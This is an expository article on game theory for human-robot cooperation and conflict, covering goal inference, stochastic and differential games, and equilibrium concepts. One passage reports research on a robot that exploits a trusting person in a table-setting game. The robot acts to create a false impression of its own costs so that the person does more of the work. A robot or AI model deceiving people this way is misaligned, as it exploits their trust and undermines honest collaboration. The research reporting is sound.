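# Game-theoretic models of cooperation and conflict between autonomous systems and people

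## Players, payoffs and hidden goals

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on more than one decision-maker. Mathematicians and economists developed it to analyse markets and military conflict, and engineers now also use it to plan how a machine should act beside a person. The machine, usually called a "robot" for short, may be a kitchen arm, a car or a program with no body. The robot often has no direct information about the person's goals. The same few concepts describe encounters in which the person welcomes the robot's help, those in which the person tries to beat it, and the many in between.

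### The parts of a game

In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) built a test kitchen, both in simulation and around a real robot arm, where a robot and a person make a meal together, taking turns with one action each. The robot and the person are the players. The state describes everything that affects the next move, such as which ingredients are on the worktop and whether the stove is on. An action is a single step a player can take, such as fetching the salt. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of taking each one. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player, and each player's payoffs from single steps add up over the meal.

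*The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) lists a further element, information, which is what a player knows when choosing. A player's policy can depend only on what that player knows. For example, a robot that does not know what the meal is cannot follow the rule "fetch salt if the meal is stew", although the person can.

Different fields use different terms for the same concepts. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) matches the terms of game theory one by one with those of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. A strategy in game theory is called a policy in reinforcement learning, and a payoff is called a reward.

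In a Markov game, the next state depends only on the present state, the players' current actions and possibly chance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes a compact version with one robot and one human, who both see the state and act simultaneously. The human's policy depends on the state and a goal, while the robot's depends only on the state.

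Each player has its own payoff function. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) define separate running totals of payoff for the robot and the human, and point out that the robot does not control the human's actions. A robot that could choose both players' actions would compute the best pair of policies, but a real robot chooses only its own, so it has to average over the policies the person may be following.

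### Shared, opposed and mixed payoffs

In mathematical terms, the relationship between robot and person is the relation between their two payoff functions. Game theorists distinguish three classes.

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff, whatever they do. The kitchen example fits this description if the robot's success is measured only by whether the person gets the meal they want. The robot does not need to want the meal for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches someone's mornings and should learn to get coffee for that person, not to want coffee itself. The robot can also share the person's payoff without fully knowing what it is, as when it is unsure whether the pan is for stew. Even when both players know the payoff, they can get in each other's way by reaching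 for the same pan, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists coordination among the difficulties of such games.

In a zero-sum game the payoffs add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Ghose and colleagues also tested a game of hide-and-seek, in which a seeker robot hunts a small wheeled robot controlled by a person. The game is zero-sum if the seeker loses one point to the hider for every step before the capture. This is a slight idealisation, because each hider in the experiment privately follows one of several routes to a hiding place. If the hider gains something from reaching that place besides staying free, the two payoffs no longer cancel.

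A general-sum game can have any payoff functions, so the class includes both of the others and every mixture of the two. One example is two cars, one driven by a robot and one by a person, that reach a crossing at the same time. The payoffs below are the ones Garrido-Merchán gives for the game of chicken, with the robot car's payoff listed first.

| | Person yields | Person goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
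| **Robot goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver does best by going while the other yields, but if the other car is going anyway, yielding is better (a payoff of 2 rather than 0). The drivers disagree about who should wait but agree that they should not crash, so neither of the two purer classes can represent the crossing.

"Cooperative" has another meaning in economics. Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can secure through binding agreements and how their members could divide the proceeds. It uses a function that assigns a worth to every possible coalition, so Garrido-Merchán treats coalitional games as a separate class. Nothing in the kitchen binds the person or the robot to an agreement, so even their common-payoff game belongs to noncooperative game theory, in which each player chooses independently. Li and colleagues stress that the name does not rule out cooperative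 behaviour. Players can cooperate without enforcement in a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player gains by changing only its own, because cooperating suits each of them.

### The hidden goal as a type

Game theorists call what a player privately knows about itself its type. For a person working beside a robot, the type is usually a goal, such as the dish the person has in mind, but it can be anything private that affects the person's choices. Nikolaidis and colleagues found that people kept to a few of the many possible ways to complete a task with a robot, so the researchers grouped participants into types by their preferred way of working. In other experiments, they defined types by how willing a person was to adapt to the robot.

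The economist John Harsanyi found a way to represent private knowledge in an ordinary game. Chance moves first, drawing a type for a player and showing it only to that player. The other player knows only the probabilities of the draw, called the prior. In the test kitchen the prior is uniform, so each of the 30 recipes starts with a probability of one in thirty. Once the person begins to act, the robot replaces the prior with a belief, which is the probability it gives each possible goal based on what it has seen.

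Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each goal after an action is observed. It equals the goal's current probability times the probability of that action under the goal, divided by the sum of these products over all goals. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that stew and parfait are the only possible dishes and are equally likely. The person fetches salt with probability 0.8 if making stew and 0.2 if making parfait. The robot sees the person fetch salt. Multiplying each dish's starting probability by its probability of salt gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for stew and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for parfait, which sum to 0.5. The robot's belief in stew is therefore 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. This result depends on the starting probabilities as well as the evidence. If stew had started at 0.1, the same observation would have raised it to 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31, and parfait would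 still be the better guess.

If the person fetches a spoon, which has probability 0.3 under either recipe, both products are 0.15 and the belief stays at 0.5. It would also stay at 0.5 if the probability were 0.01 under both. An action gives information about the person's goal only if it is more probable under one goal than another.

How much an action reveals therefore depends on which goals are being compared. In the recipes used by Ghose and colleagues, adding salt distinguishes stew from parfait, which takes sugar. It does little to distinguish stew from salad, which also takes salt and shares four other basic ingredients with stew. The researchers trained a neural network to identify the recipe from a sequence of actions, using 10,000 simulated sequences for each recipe. It was right for about 84 per cent of the held-out test sequences, and they attributed the errors to steps that recipes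 share. A robot that only watches must wait until the person reaches a choice on which the candidate goals differ, but a robot can also probe by acting so that such a choice comes up sooner.

A robot that forms beliefs this way also cannot recognize a goal it did not start with. The robot in the test kitchen has a complete list of candidate recipes, and the person follows one recipe throughout. If a recipe were missing from the list, its probability would be zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence could raise it. A person could be making pancakes while the robot divided its belief among the dishes it knows. Giving an action zero probability causes a similar problem. A parfait needs no salt, so a strict reading of the recipe would change the 0.2 in the example to zero, and the robot would permanently rule out parfait if the person picked up the salt by mistake.

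### Learning from someone who takes no notice

The 0.8 and the 0.2 come from a model of the person. Bayes' rule turns that model into a belief about the person, so the belief can be no better than the model. Ghose and colleagues collect a bank of plausible ways to pursue each goal and average over them. If the person fetches salt next in four of five listed ways to make stew, the probability of fetching salt next, given that goal, is 0.8.

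Inverse reinforcement learning is a more general method that needs no list of routines. It uses a record of what someone did to infer the reward function that the person was maximising. When the candidates are limited to a short list of goals, it becomes goal inference as in the kitchen. In its simplest form, the method rests on the assumption that the behaviour is optimal. Even with that strong assumption, the answer isn't unique, because many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. (A payoff of zero for everything makes *any* behaviour optimal.) Some early algorithms picked one candidate by a rule of thumb. Others put a prior over reward functions and updated it, which is the Bayesian procedure above on a larger scale.

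People are not optimal, so most later work uses the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, which *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes as one of the most common behavioural models in the field. Let Q(s, a, g) be the total payoff that a person with goal g can expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Then

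P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a, g)),

where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to": the probabilities of all the available actions must add up to one. Better actions are more probable, and worse ones remain possible. The number β sets how sharply the person tells them apart. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain.

The kitchen numbers follow from this formula. Suppose only salt and sugar are on the shelf, salt is worth one unit more than sugar to someone making stew, and the reverse holds for parfait. With β at about 1.39, the person fetches the right jar with probability 0.8, as before. If the robot's designer sets β twice as high, the robot takes that probability to be 0.94, and seeing the person fetch salt once raises its belief in stew from 0.5 to 0.94. If the lower β is correct, one in five people who fetch salt are making parfait, but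 the robot assumes one in seventeen. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from both experiments and theory, that overestimating β is particularly harmful to the inference, and that estimating β from the person's behaviour avoids much of the harm.

The formula also has some theoretical support. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a derivation in which the Boltzmann policy is the best available to a person who starts out indifferent between the actions and can put only limited effort into finding out which is best. But the formula gives odd results when an option is duplicated, a problem related to an objection that the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. If the shelf holds a second, identical jar of salt, the formula treats it as a third option. At the same β, seeing someone fetch salt then raises the belief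 in stew to only 0.73, although the person and the recipes are the same.

It is not settled how much the model's errors matter. *Human irrationality* (2021) applied the default Boltzmann model to simulated people with other kinds of irrationality, such as short-sighted planning, and found that inference became much less accurate. In many cases, assuming the right kind of irrationality improved inference greatly, even when its degree was wrong. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that a Boltzmann model can approximate many systematic biases once β fits the person. The results are compatible because the first concerns a default β and the second an estimated one. But even with a better β, the model draws each action independently, so it treats a mistake that a person makes every time as a series of unrelated random errors. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*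 (2022) instead uses a distribution over whole policies, which allows habits to persist, and it predicted people's behavior better in its experiments.

All these models, noisy or not, also assume that the person acts, in the words of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, "as if no robot exists". In a game, this is the assumption that matters most. The robot only observes, and the person ignores what it may be learning. That is reasonable for someone filmed from a distance, but much less so for someone sharing a kitchen with the robot. An efficient cook would not stop to show the robot where the spare beans are, so making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot to make it.

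A person who wants a robot's help does worse by ignoring what it infers from their actions. In a small simulated cooking game in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), a noisily rational person who ignored the robot's inferences got the right dish 46 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when the person and the robot each took the other's reasoning into account. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows how such failures happen. A person who ignores the robot picks at random among the ingredients the recipe allows, and often picks one that other recipes also use.

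The assumption fails for the opposite reason in Ghose and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, where the hider leaves its route to dodge whenever the seeker comes into view. A seeker that simply closed the distance kept triggering these dodges, so its estimate of the hider's route went wrong.

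## One game form for shared, opposed and mixed interests

The hider dodges in response to the seeker, and someone who wants a robot's help may also act with the robot in mind. To plan for either person, the robot needs a model in which both sides make choices and each may know things the other does not. The partially observable stochastic game is a very general model of this kind. "Stochastic game" is another name for a Markov game, and "partially observable" means a player may see only part of the state.

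### The components of the game

*Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (Krusniak, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the game for any number of players. The components below are for two players, a robot R and a person H, with private types and a discount factor added.

- **States**, s.
- **Actions**, a_R and a_H, one for each player at every step.
- **Transitions**, T(s′ | s, a_R, a_H), the probability that the next state is s′ after the two actions.
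- **Observations**, z_R and z_H. Player i receives z_i with probability O_i(z_i | s′). The robot's camera may miss a jar that the person is standing in front of.
- **Types**, θ_R and θ_H. The person's type may be a recipe.
- **A prior**, the probability of each starting state and pair of types. Both players know it.
- **A discount factor**, γ, usually between 0 and 1. A payoff t steps away counts γ^t times as much as one now, so with γ = 0.9 a point ten steps ahead is worth about 0.35 of a point today.
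- **Payoff functions**, r_R and r_H, which depend on the state, both actions and both types.

Player i's policy π_i gives the probability of each action, based on the player's own type and everything it has observed so far. The player wants to maximise

U_i(π_R, π_H) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · r_i(s_t, a_R,t, a_H,t, θ_R, θ_H) ],

where E is the average over the prior, chance events and any random choices by the players. Both policies affect both totals, so neither player can find its best policy without some assumption about the other's.

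Krusniak and colleagues' definition has no separate types, but it is no less general without them. A modeller can store the recipe as a fixed part of the state that only the person observes. The robot's payoff can depend on that hidden part too, as it does when the robot is helping.

### Special cases

Simpler models result from restricting who gets what payoff and who knows what.

| Case | Payoffs | Information | What the robot looks for |
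|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent decision problem | Only r_R matters, because the person follows a fixed rule | The robot may see all of the state or part of it | Its own best policy |
| Cooperative game with one informed player | r_R = r_H | The person knows the goal, the robot does not | Its part in the best pair of policies |
| Zero-sum game with one informed player | r_R = −r_H | The person knows the goal, the robot does not | The policy that does best against the person's strongest reply |
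| General-sum game | Any | Either player or both may have private knowledge | Its part in an equilibrium |

The noisily rational cook who ignores the robot belongs in the top row. That cook's behaviour is a fixed function of the state and the recipe, so the robot can treat the cook as part of its surroundings. If the robot knows the recipe and sees everything else, it faces a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of one decision-maker acting over time. If the recipe is hidden, it faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP) and must maintain a belief about the recipe. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning belongs in the second row, and non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in the third.

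Restrictions on payoffs are independent of restrictions on information. Two players with identical payoffs may each see things that the other misses. This is a decentralised POMDP, which is much harder to solve than a cooperative game with one informed player. The informed player can also be the robot. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) study a robot that knows both players' objectives interacting with a person who knows only their own.

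### Continuous movement

Discrete steps suit a kitchen where the players take turns, but two players pushing the same handle move continuously. Engineers model continuous movement with a differential game, in which the state changes according to a differential equation that contains both players' actions. They usually write the game in terms of costs, which are payoffs with the sign reversed, and each player minimises its own cost.

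The most common version has linear dynamics and quadratic costs. For two players i and j,

dx/dt = A·x + B_i·u_i + B_j·u_j,

J_i = ∫ ( xᵀ Q_i x + u_iᵀ R_ii u_i + u_jᵀ R_ij u_j ) dt.

The state x might list the handle's speed and its distance from a target, and u_i is the force that player i applies. The matrices A, B_i and B_j describe the physics. Q_i sets how much the errors in x matter to player i, R_ii how much its own effort matters, and R_ij how much the other player's effort matters. Because the costs are quadratic, doubling an error quadruples its cost.

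*Inverse Linear–Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (Günther, Thömmes et al., 2025) gives the conditions for a feedback Nash equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which each player responds continuously to the current state. Each player's force is u_i = −K_i·x, so it grows in proportion to the error. The gain K_i equals R_ii⁻¹ B_iᵀ P_i, where the matrix P_i measures the cost player i still faces from each state. Solving a Riccati equation backwards from the end of the task gives P_i. With two players, each player's equation contains the other's gain, so the two equations have to be solved together. The paper also adds random disturbances of constant size to the movement, which do not change the equilibrium gains.

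Real robot arms and cars have nonlinear dynamics. A common remedy, described in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025), is to approximate the dynamics as linear and the costs as quadratic around the current plan, solve that game, and repeat with the new plan. The method becomes less reliable as the real interaction departs from the approximation. Constraints are another complication, which *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control* (2026) addresses.

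The basic linear-quadratic game resembles the stochastic game in having a state that changes over time, but differs in what the players know. Both players see the state x and know both cost functions. Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche (2026), in *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games*, drop the assumption that the cost functions are known. Their method keeps a probability distribution over the weights in a player's cost function and updates it by Bayes' rule with every new measurement. It can recover the weights only up to a common factor, because doubling all of a player's costs does not change the player's behavior. It also depends on the players already being close to a feedback Nash equilibrium. *Limited Information Shared Control* (2022) gives some support for this condition, citing experimental evidence that people who interact by touch converge to such an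 equilibrium.

### How a weight turns help into opposition

A small example shows how much the relationship depends on a single number. A handle is 12 cm from where a person wants it. The person and the robot each push it once, at the same time, moving it h and r centimetres respectively towards the target. The remaining error is e = 12 − h − r. The person minimises e² + h², and the robot minimises w·e² + r², where w is the weight the robot puts on the person's error.

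At the person's best push, the derivative of the person's cost with respect to h is zero, which gives h = e. The same step for the robot gives r = w·e. Substituting both into the definition of e gives e = 12 / (2 + w).

| Robot's weight on the person's error, w | Robot's push (cm) | Person's push (cm) | Remaining error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
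| −0.5 | −4 | 8 | 8 |

The sign of w determines whether the robot helps or hinders, and its size determines how strongly. The person's own push falls to 2 cm beside a very helpful robot and rises to 8 cm against a hostile one, although the person's cost function is the same in every row. For weights below −1, there is no equilibrium because the robot always gains more from pushing the handle further away than it loses through the extra effort. A model of strong opposition therefore needs a limit on force or a steeper cost of effort.

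By contrast, a weight on the person's effort, such as a 5·h² term in the robot's cost, would change nothing in the table, because the robot takes the person's push as given when it chooses its own. The weight does matter in a longer movement, because the robot's push changes the error a moment later and the person responds to that error. The robot can therefore reduce or increase the person's effort, which is why R_ij appears in the Riccati equation for player i.

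*A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* (Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet, 2012) classifies physical interactions by whose error and effort each partner minimises. In co-activity, each partner minimises only its own error and effort, while in collaboration each also minimises the other's. Competition differs from collaboration mainly by a change of sign. An assistant attends only to the other's needs and disregards its own effort, and most "collaborative robots" sold to industry are assistants in this sense. A teacher reduces the student's error but also saves its own effort, which leaves the student something to do.

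They tested the scheme on two simulated people moving a shared mass two metres along a line, and measured effort as squared force summed over the movement. An assistant exerted 2.7 times as much effort as the person it served. Two collaborators exerted about the same total effort as that pair, but divided it evenly and arrived sooner. The simulated teacher exerted 0.75 times as much effort as a hard-working student and 3.59 times as much as a lazy one with the same cost function, so, as with the handle, a player's cost function alone did not determine how much that player did.

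In another simulation, the two partners had different targets, and each minimised only its own error and effort, giving zero weight to the other's. The movement took more than 20 per cent longer than in the other simulations, and at the end the partners were still pushing against each other with a force of about half a newton. A weight of zero therefore amounts to indifference only if the goals are compatible. *Perspectives on human-human sensorimotor interactions for the design of rehabilitation robots* summarises the competitive class as partners who consider only their own error and effort, with no negative weight on the other's.

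The two kinds of opposition can be impossible to tell apart in a single encounter. Suppose the robot ignores the person's error and minimises r² plus the squared distance of the handle from its starting point. At equilibrium the robot pushes −4 cm and the person pushes 8 cm, exactly as with w = −0.5. A second trial can distinguish the two if the handle starts halfway to the person's target. A robot still aiming for the original starting point pushes the handle back 6 cm, while a robot with the negative weight pushes it back only 2 cm.

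The simulations are limited evidence for a general theory. Jarrassé and colleagues translated the partners' separate cost functions into a single one, then used a standard one-controller method to produce the simulations. They also report that the run with two targets did not end in a Nash equilibrium. Their work supports the claim that cost functions can describe many kinds of relationship, but they did not solve all of these relationships as games.

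Li, Carboni and colleagues (2019), in *Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction*, came closer to doing so on a real robot. A person held a handle at the end of a robot arm and moved it to a target that both knew. The robot did not know the person's control law, meaning how strongly the person would respond to an error. It predicted the next movement from its own force and its current estimate of that law. It attributed any difference between the predicted and actual movement to a mistake in the estimate, corrected the estimate, and recomputed its own best response. In the handle example, a robot that expected a push of 6 cm and found the handle 2 cm short would revise its estimate of the push to 4 cm.

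According to the abstract, the controller kept the interaction stable, identified the partner's control law precisely and completed the task with minimum effort. In their commentary on the work, *Ask this robot for a helping hand*, Drnach and Ting (2019) report that the simulated robot adapted both to a person whose strategy changed slowly, as in someone regaining strength, and to one whose strategy varied a great deal. With healthy volunteers, the robot gave more help when the person was too weak to finish the reach, and it moved by itself from assisting to competing as the person improved. One controller therefore covered a range of relationships, and its estimate of the person determined where in that range it operated. Because the target was known throughout, the experiment shows a robot learning how a person pursues a goal, which is an easier problem than learning which goal it is. Drnach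 and Ting add that the theory would need extending to nonlinear or unknown dynamics before it suited an exoskeleton.

Günther and colleagues cover a narrower range of relationships because they require Q_i to be positive and the weight on the other player's effort to be zero or more. A zero-sum game breaks these conditions, since one player's weights must be the negatives of the other's. Bianchin and colleagues state that differential games can model collaborative, competitive and mixed encounters. This is true of the general form, but their own method uses only non-negative costs. It can therefore represent rivals with different targets, but not a game in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

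### Beliefs about beliefs

A partially observable stochastic game can describe every relationship between players, but it is of little use if nobody can solve it. Solving it becomes difficult when both players have private observations. Krusniak and colleagues give the example of two drones, a pursuer and an evader, each of which sees only what is in front of it. The pursuer starts to the east or the west, and the evader does not know which, so it has a belief about the pursuer's position. To predict the evader, the pursuer needs a belief about that belief, because the evader may or may not have glanced the right way. The evader then needs a belief about the pursuer's belief, and so on without end.

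In a POMDP, the single player can plan from one belief instead of its whole history of observations. Krusniak and colleagues note that games have no widely used equivalent. The interactive POMDP explicitly represents beliefs about beliefs, but only to a chosen depth, and the space of possible beliefs grows exponentially with that depth. Other planners represent only beliefs about the state, so they miss any advantage in misleading the opponent.

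Without beliefs to summarise the past, a policy has to specify an action for every possible history. Suppose that each player has three actions, makes five moves and receives one of two observations between moves. Each player can then face 31 different histories and has 3³¹ deterministic policies, or about 600 trillion. The number of pairs of policies is the square of that.

Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that planning in these games is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even for two players with identical payoffs. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In 2007 Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk placed the version with two competing teams in a class that is at least as hard. Krusniak and colleagues understate the difficulty when they describe planning in these games as NP-hard, which means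 that it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast. These are worst-case results, and particular games can be easy. For example, the linear-quadratic game, in which both players see the whole state, reduces to a few coupled equations.

One-sided information removes the endless sequence of beliefs about beliefs. In the kitchen, the robot's belief about the recipe depends on the prior and on actions that both players see, so a person who knows how the robot updates its belief can calculate that belief too. After the salt, both know that the robot gives stew a probability of 0.8. The robot has no private information, so the two need to track only the state, the recipe and the robot's belief. They still have to find their policies together, because the robot needs to know the person's policy to update its belief, and the person's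 best policy depends on how the robot will act on that belief.

This simplification fails if the robot has a private camera or the person cannot tell whether it recognised the jar, because the person must then form a belief about the robot's belief. Even without these complications, few cooks will use Bayes' rule to work out what the robot believes, so the argument is more reliable as mathematics than as a description of how people reason.

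Krusniak and colleagues tackled the two-sided case by limiting how far each player looks back and ahead. Their solver keeps a large set of possible histories of the game, each with a state and the observations both players might have received. It simulates a few steps ahead from a sample of these and adjusts each player's policy to lower that player's expected cost, repeating this until the costs stop improving. Each drone then carries out the first step of its plan, makes a new observation and plans again.

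The solver avoids beliefs about beliefs because, in the basic design, the imagined histories do not depend on what the planning drone has observed, so the same set serves both players. But if one player departs from the equilibrium, or the two settle on different equilibria, the histories diverge from what actually happened. Krusniak and colleagues correct for this by forcing a small share of the histories to match the drone's observations, which makes the model of the opponent less accurate. In pursuit games and a warehouse task, the planners looked around when it was useful, and they beat opponents that planned without considering future observations.

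The method's assumptions are strong for an encounter with a person. All cost functions are public, so a hidden goal must be modelled as a hidden part of the state. The dynamics, observations and payoffs must vary smoothly, which a list of 30 recipes does not, and players never randomise. The method does not yet run in real time. Its procedure for adjusting the policies is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, although Krusniak and colleagues found that it usually converged well enough. Programs that play Stratego and Diplomacy have found strong strategies for much larger games with hidden information, but only after long and computationally intensive training.

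### Two meanings of "unified"

Researchers use "unified" for two different achievements. In one, they solve a single game that covers shared, opposed and mixed interests for an equilibrium. The person's behaviour is part of the solution, so it changes when the payoffs change. The controller of Li, Carboni and colleagues is a restricted example. Franceschi, Pedrocchi and Beschi, in *Human–Robot Role Arbitration via Differential Game Theory*, consider both cooperative and noncooperative games as ways of deciding whether the person or the robot should lead.

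In the other, they keep one planning rule for the robot and change the costs or the model of the person. The rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected payoff, given how the person is likely to respond. Nikolaidis and colleagues applied it to a robot assistant that shares the person's payoff and has to learn it, and to a robot that knows more than the person and has its own payoff. For the second robot, they modelled the person either as remembering only recent steps or as giving the best reply to the robot's last action. Ghose and colleagues also took this approach when they used the critical-decision-point planner in both the kitchen and the hide-and-seek game. The rule is much easier to compute than an equilibrium, but the designer has to supply a model of the person's behaviour.

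Losey and Sadigh describe a game in which a robot and a person set a table in two rounds. In each round, either of them can bring up to two plates, but they cannot both carry plates. At the end, each gets one point for every plate on the table. Each also loses points for carrying. The loss in each round is the square of the number of plates that player carried, multiplied by 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The person does not know the robot's multiplier.

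| How the robot models the person | Robot's plates, by round | Person's plates, by round | Robot's payoff | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already knows the robot's cost | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Will believe any cost the robot chooses | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Trusts the robot not to mislead | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The trusting person assumes that the robot acts as if its cost were common knowledge. Such a robot would bring a single plate only if its cost were between 1/3 and 1. If the person initially considered every cost from 0 to 1.5 equally likely, the person now estimates it at 2/3, more than three times the true cost, and fetches two plates to help. Because this person's response is a fixed function of the state and the belief, the robot's problem reduces from a game to an MDP whose state includes the person's belief.

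A fully rational person knows that the robot may be trying to create that impression. With the same prior, the person still carries two plates, because the robot's bringing only one is still some evidence of a high cost. If the prior strongly favours low costs, bringing one plate does not persuade a rational person, and the robot's best plan is to bring all four itself. A robot that plans for a trusting person brings just one under either prior. The payoffs are the same in every case, so choosing between these plans requires evidence about how people reason.

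Solving for an equilibrium replaces that evidence with an assumption of rationality, and it may still not give the robot a plan, because a game can have several equilibria. Losey and Sadigh have to assume that both players then follow the same one. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that most real problems have several equilibria even when the two players' payoffs are identical, and that without a way to signal, neither player can know which one the other will choose.

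## Which equilibrium fits which relationship

Game theorists have defined several kinds of equilibrium, which differ in their assumptions about who commits to what and what the players expect of each other. The effect of these differences on the outcome ranges from slight to decisive, depending on the relationship.

### One crossing, several solutions

Two cars, one driven by a robot and one by a person, again reach a crossing at the same time. In the earlier payoffs, a crash was only slightly worse than giving way, but here it is far worse. The robot's payoff is listed first.

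| | Person yields | Person goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Robot goes** | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

A pair of policies (π_R*, π_H*) is a Nash equilibrium if

U_R(π_R*, π_H*) ≥ U_R(π_R, π_H*) for every policy π_R,

and the matching condition holds for the person. Two outcomes in the table qualify: the robot goes and the person yields, or the reverse. The driver who goes would lose 2 points by yielding instead, and the driver who yields would lose 11 by going. If both yield, either could gain 2 points by going, so that outcome is not an equilibrium.

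These two equilibria are pure because each player takes one action for certain. In a mixed strategy, as Li and colleagues define it, a player draws its action at random with chosen probabilities. If the person goes with probability q, the robot's expected payoff is 4 − 14q from going and 2 − q from yielding, and these are equal when q = 2/13. The same calculation applies to the person, so there is a third equilibrium in which each car goes with probability 2/13. Each player's expected payoff is then 24/13, or about 1.85, and the cars collide with probability 4/169, or about 2.4 per cent.

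Each driver's probability of going is the one that makes the other indifferent, so if the robot lost 20 points in a crash instead of 10, it would go as often as before, and the person's probability of going would fall from 2/13 to 2/23. It is hard to believe that drivers behave this way.

A player's security value is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. For the robot, this is max over π_R of min over π_H of U_R. The robot's security value is 1, because yielding guarantees it 1 point and any chance of going lowers that guarantee. If both drivers play for security, they both yield and get 2 each, although either would have scored more by going.

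In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits to a policy, and the other (the follower) sees the commitment and chooses its best reply. The leader anticipates that reply when choosing its policy. If the robot commits to going, the person gets 1 by yielding and −10 by going, so the person yields and the robot gets 4.

The team optimum is the pair of policies with the highest total payoff. The drivers reach that total, 5, whenever exactly one of them goes. Peters (2026) points out in *Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Interaction* that a planner which computes everybody's actions by minimising a single overall cost assumes that they are all collaborating. At the crossing, such a planner would rate both outcomes equally, although each driver cares a great deal about who waits.

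### Opposed and shared payoffs

If the robot's payoffs stay the same but the person wants only to make them as low as possible, going is always better for the person. It cuts the robot's payoff from 2 to 1 if the robot yields and from 4 to −10 if the robot goes. The robot therefore yields and gets 1. It also gets 1 if either side commits first or if it plays for security.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this agreement is general. His minimax theorem states that in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions,

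max over π_R of min over π_H of U_R = min over π_H of max over π_R of U_R.

The left side is the robot's payoff when it commits first and the person makes the most damaging reply, and the right side is its payoff when the person commits first and the robot replies. The robot never does worse by replying than by committing, so the left side cannot exceed the right. By the theorem, the two are equal if the players may randomise.

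Randomising is essential in a game of hide-and-seek with two exits. The seeker gets 1 for guarding the exit that the hider uses and −1 otherwise. A seeker that announces which exit it will guard gets −1, and a seeker that knows the hider's choice gets 1. But a seeker can announce that it will toss a fair coin, without revealing the result, and get 0 on average whatever the hider does. The hider can also hold the seeker to an average of 0 by choosing its exit with a secret coin toss.

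In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium gives the same value as minimax. If an equilibrium is worth v to the robot, the person cannot reduce the robot's payoff by changing policy, so the robot's policy guarantees it at least v. The robot cannot gain by changing policy either, so the person's policy limits it to at most v. All equilibria of the game therefore have the same value, and each player can take its policy from any of them, whichever one the other player uses. At the original crossing, by contrast, two drivers who follow different pure equilibria either crash or both wait.

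With common payoffs, the team optimum is always a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can raise a payoff that is already as high as possible. But there may also be worse equilibria. Suppose both drivers care only about total delay, and the robot drives a slow lorry. Each gets 5 if the person goes first, 3 if the lorry goes first, 2 if both wait and −20 if they crash. Letting the lorry go first is an equilibrium, because the payoff would fall to 2 if only the robot changed its move and to −20 if only the person did. They would both have to change their moves to reach 5.

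A visible commitment by either driver solves this problem. If the lorry clearly stops, the person goes, and both get 5. When the payoffs are the same, it does not matter which driver commits first.

### Who commits, and who knows it

Choosing a solution concept for a general-sum game means making an assumption about commitment. At the first crossing, the robot gets 4 if it leads, 1 if the person leads and 24/13 in the mixed equilibrium. *On Game-Theoretic Planning with Unknown Opponents' Objectives* (Liu, 2023) uses Nash equilibrium because traffic mostly lacks an agreed order of moves. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes both leader-follower and Nash planners, and one for a three-lane highway that combines the two approaches.

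A player who moves first leads only if the follower knows of the commitment and the leader cannot take it back. It is difficult for a robot car with reliable emergency brakes to commit to going, because once the person is in the crossing, braking gives the robot a payoff of 1 and going gives it −10. A person who knows that the robot will brake has no reason to wait for it.

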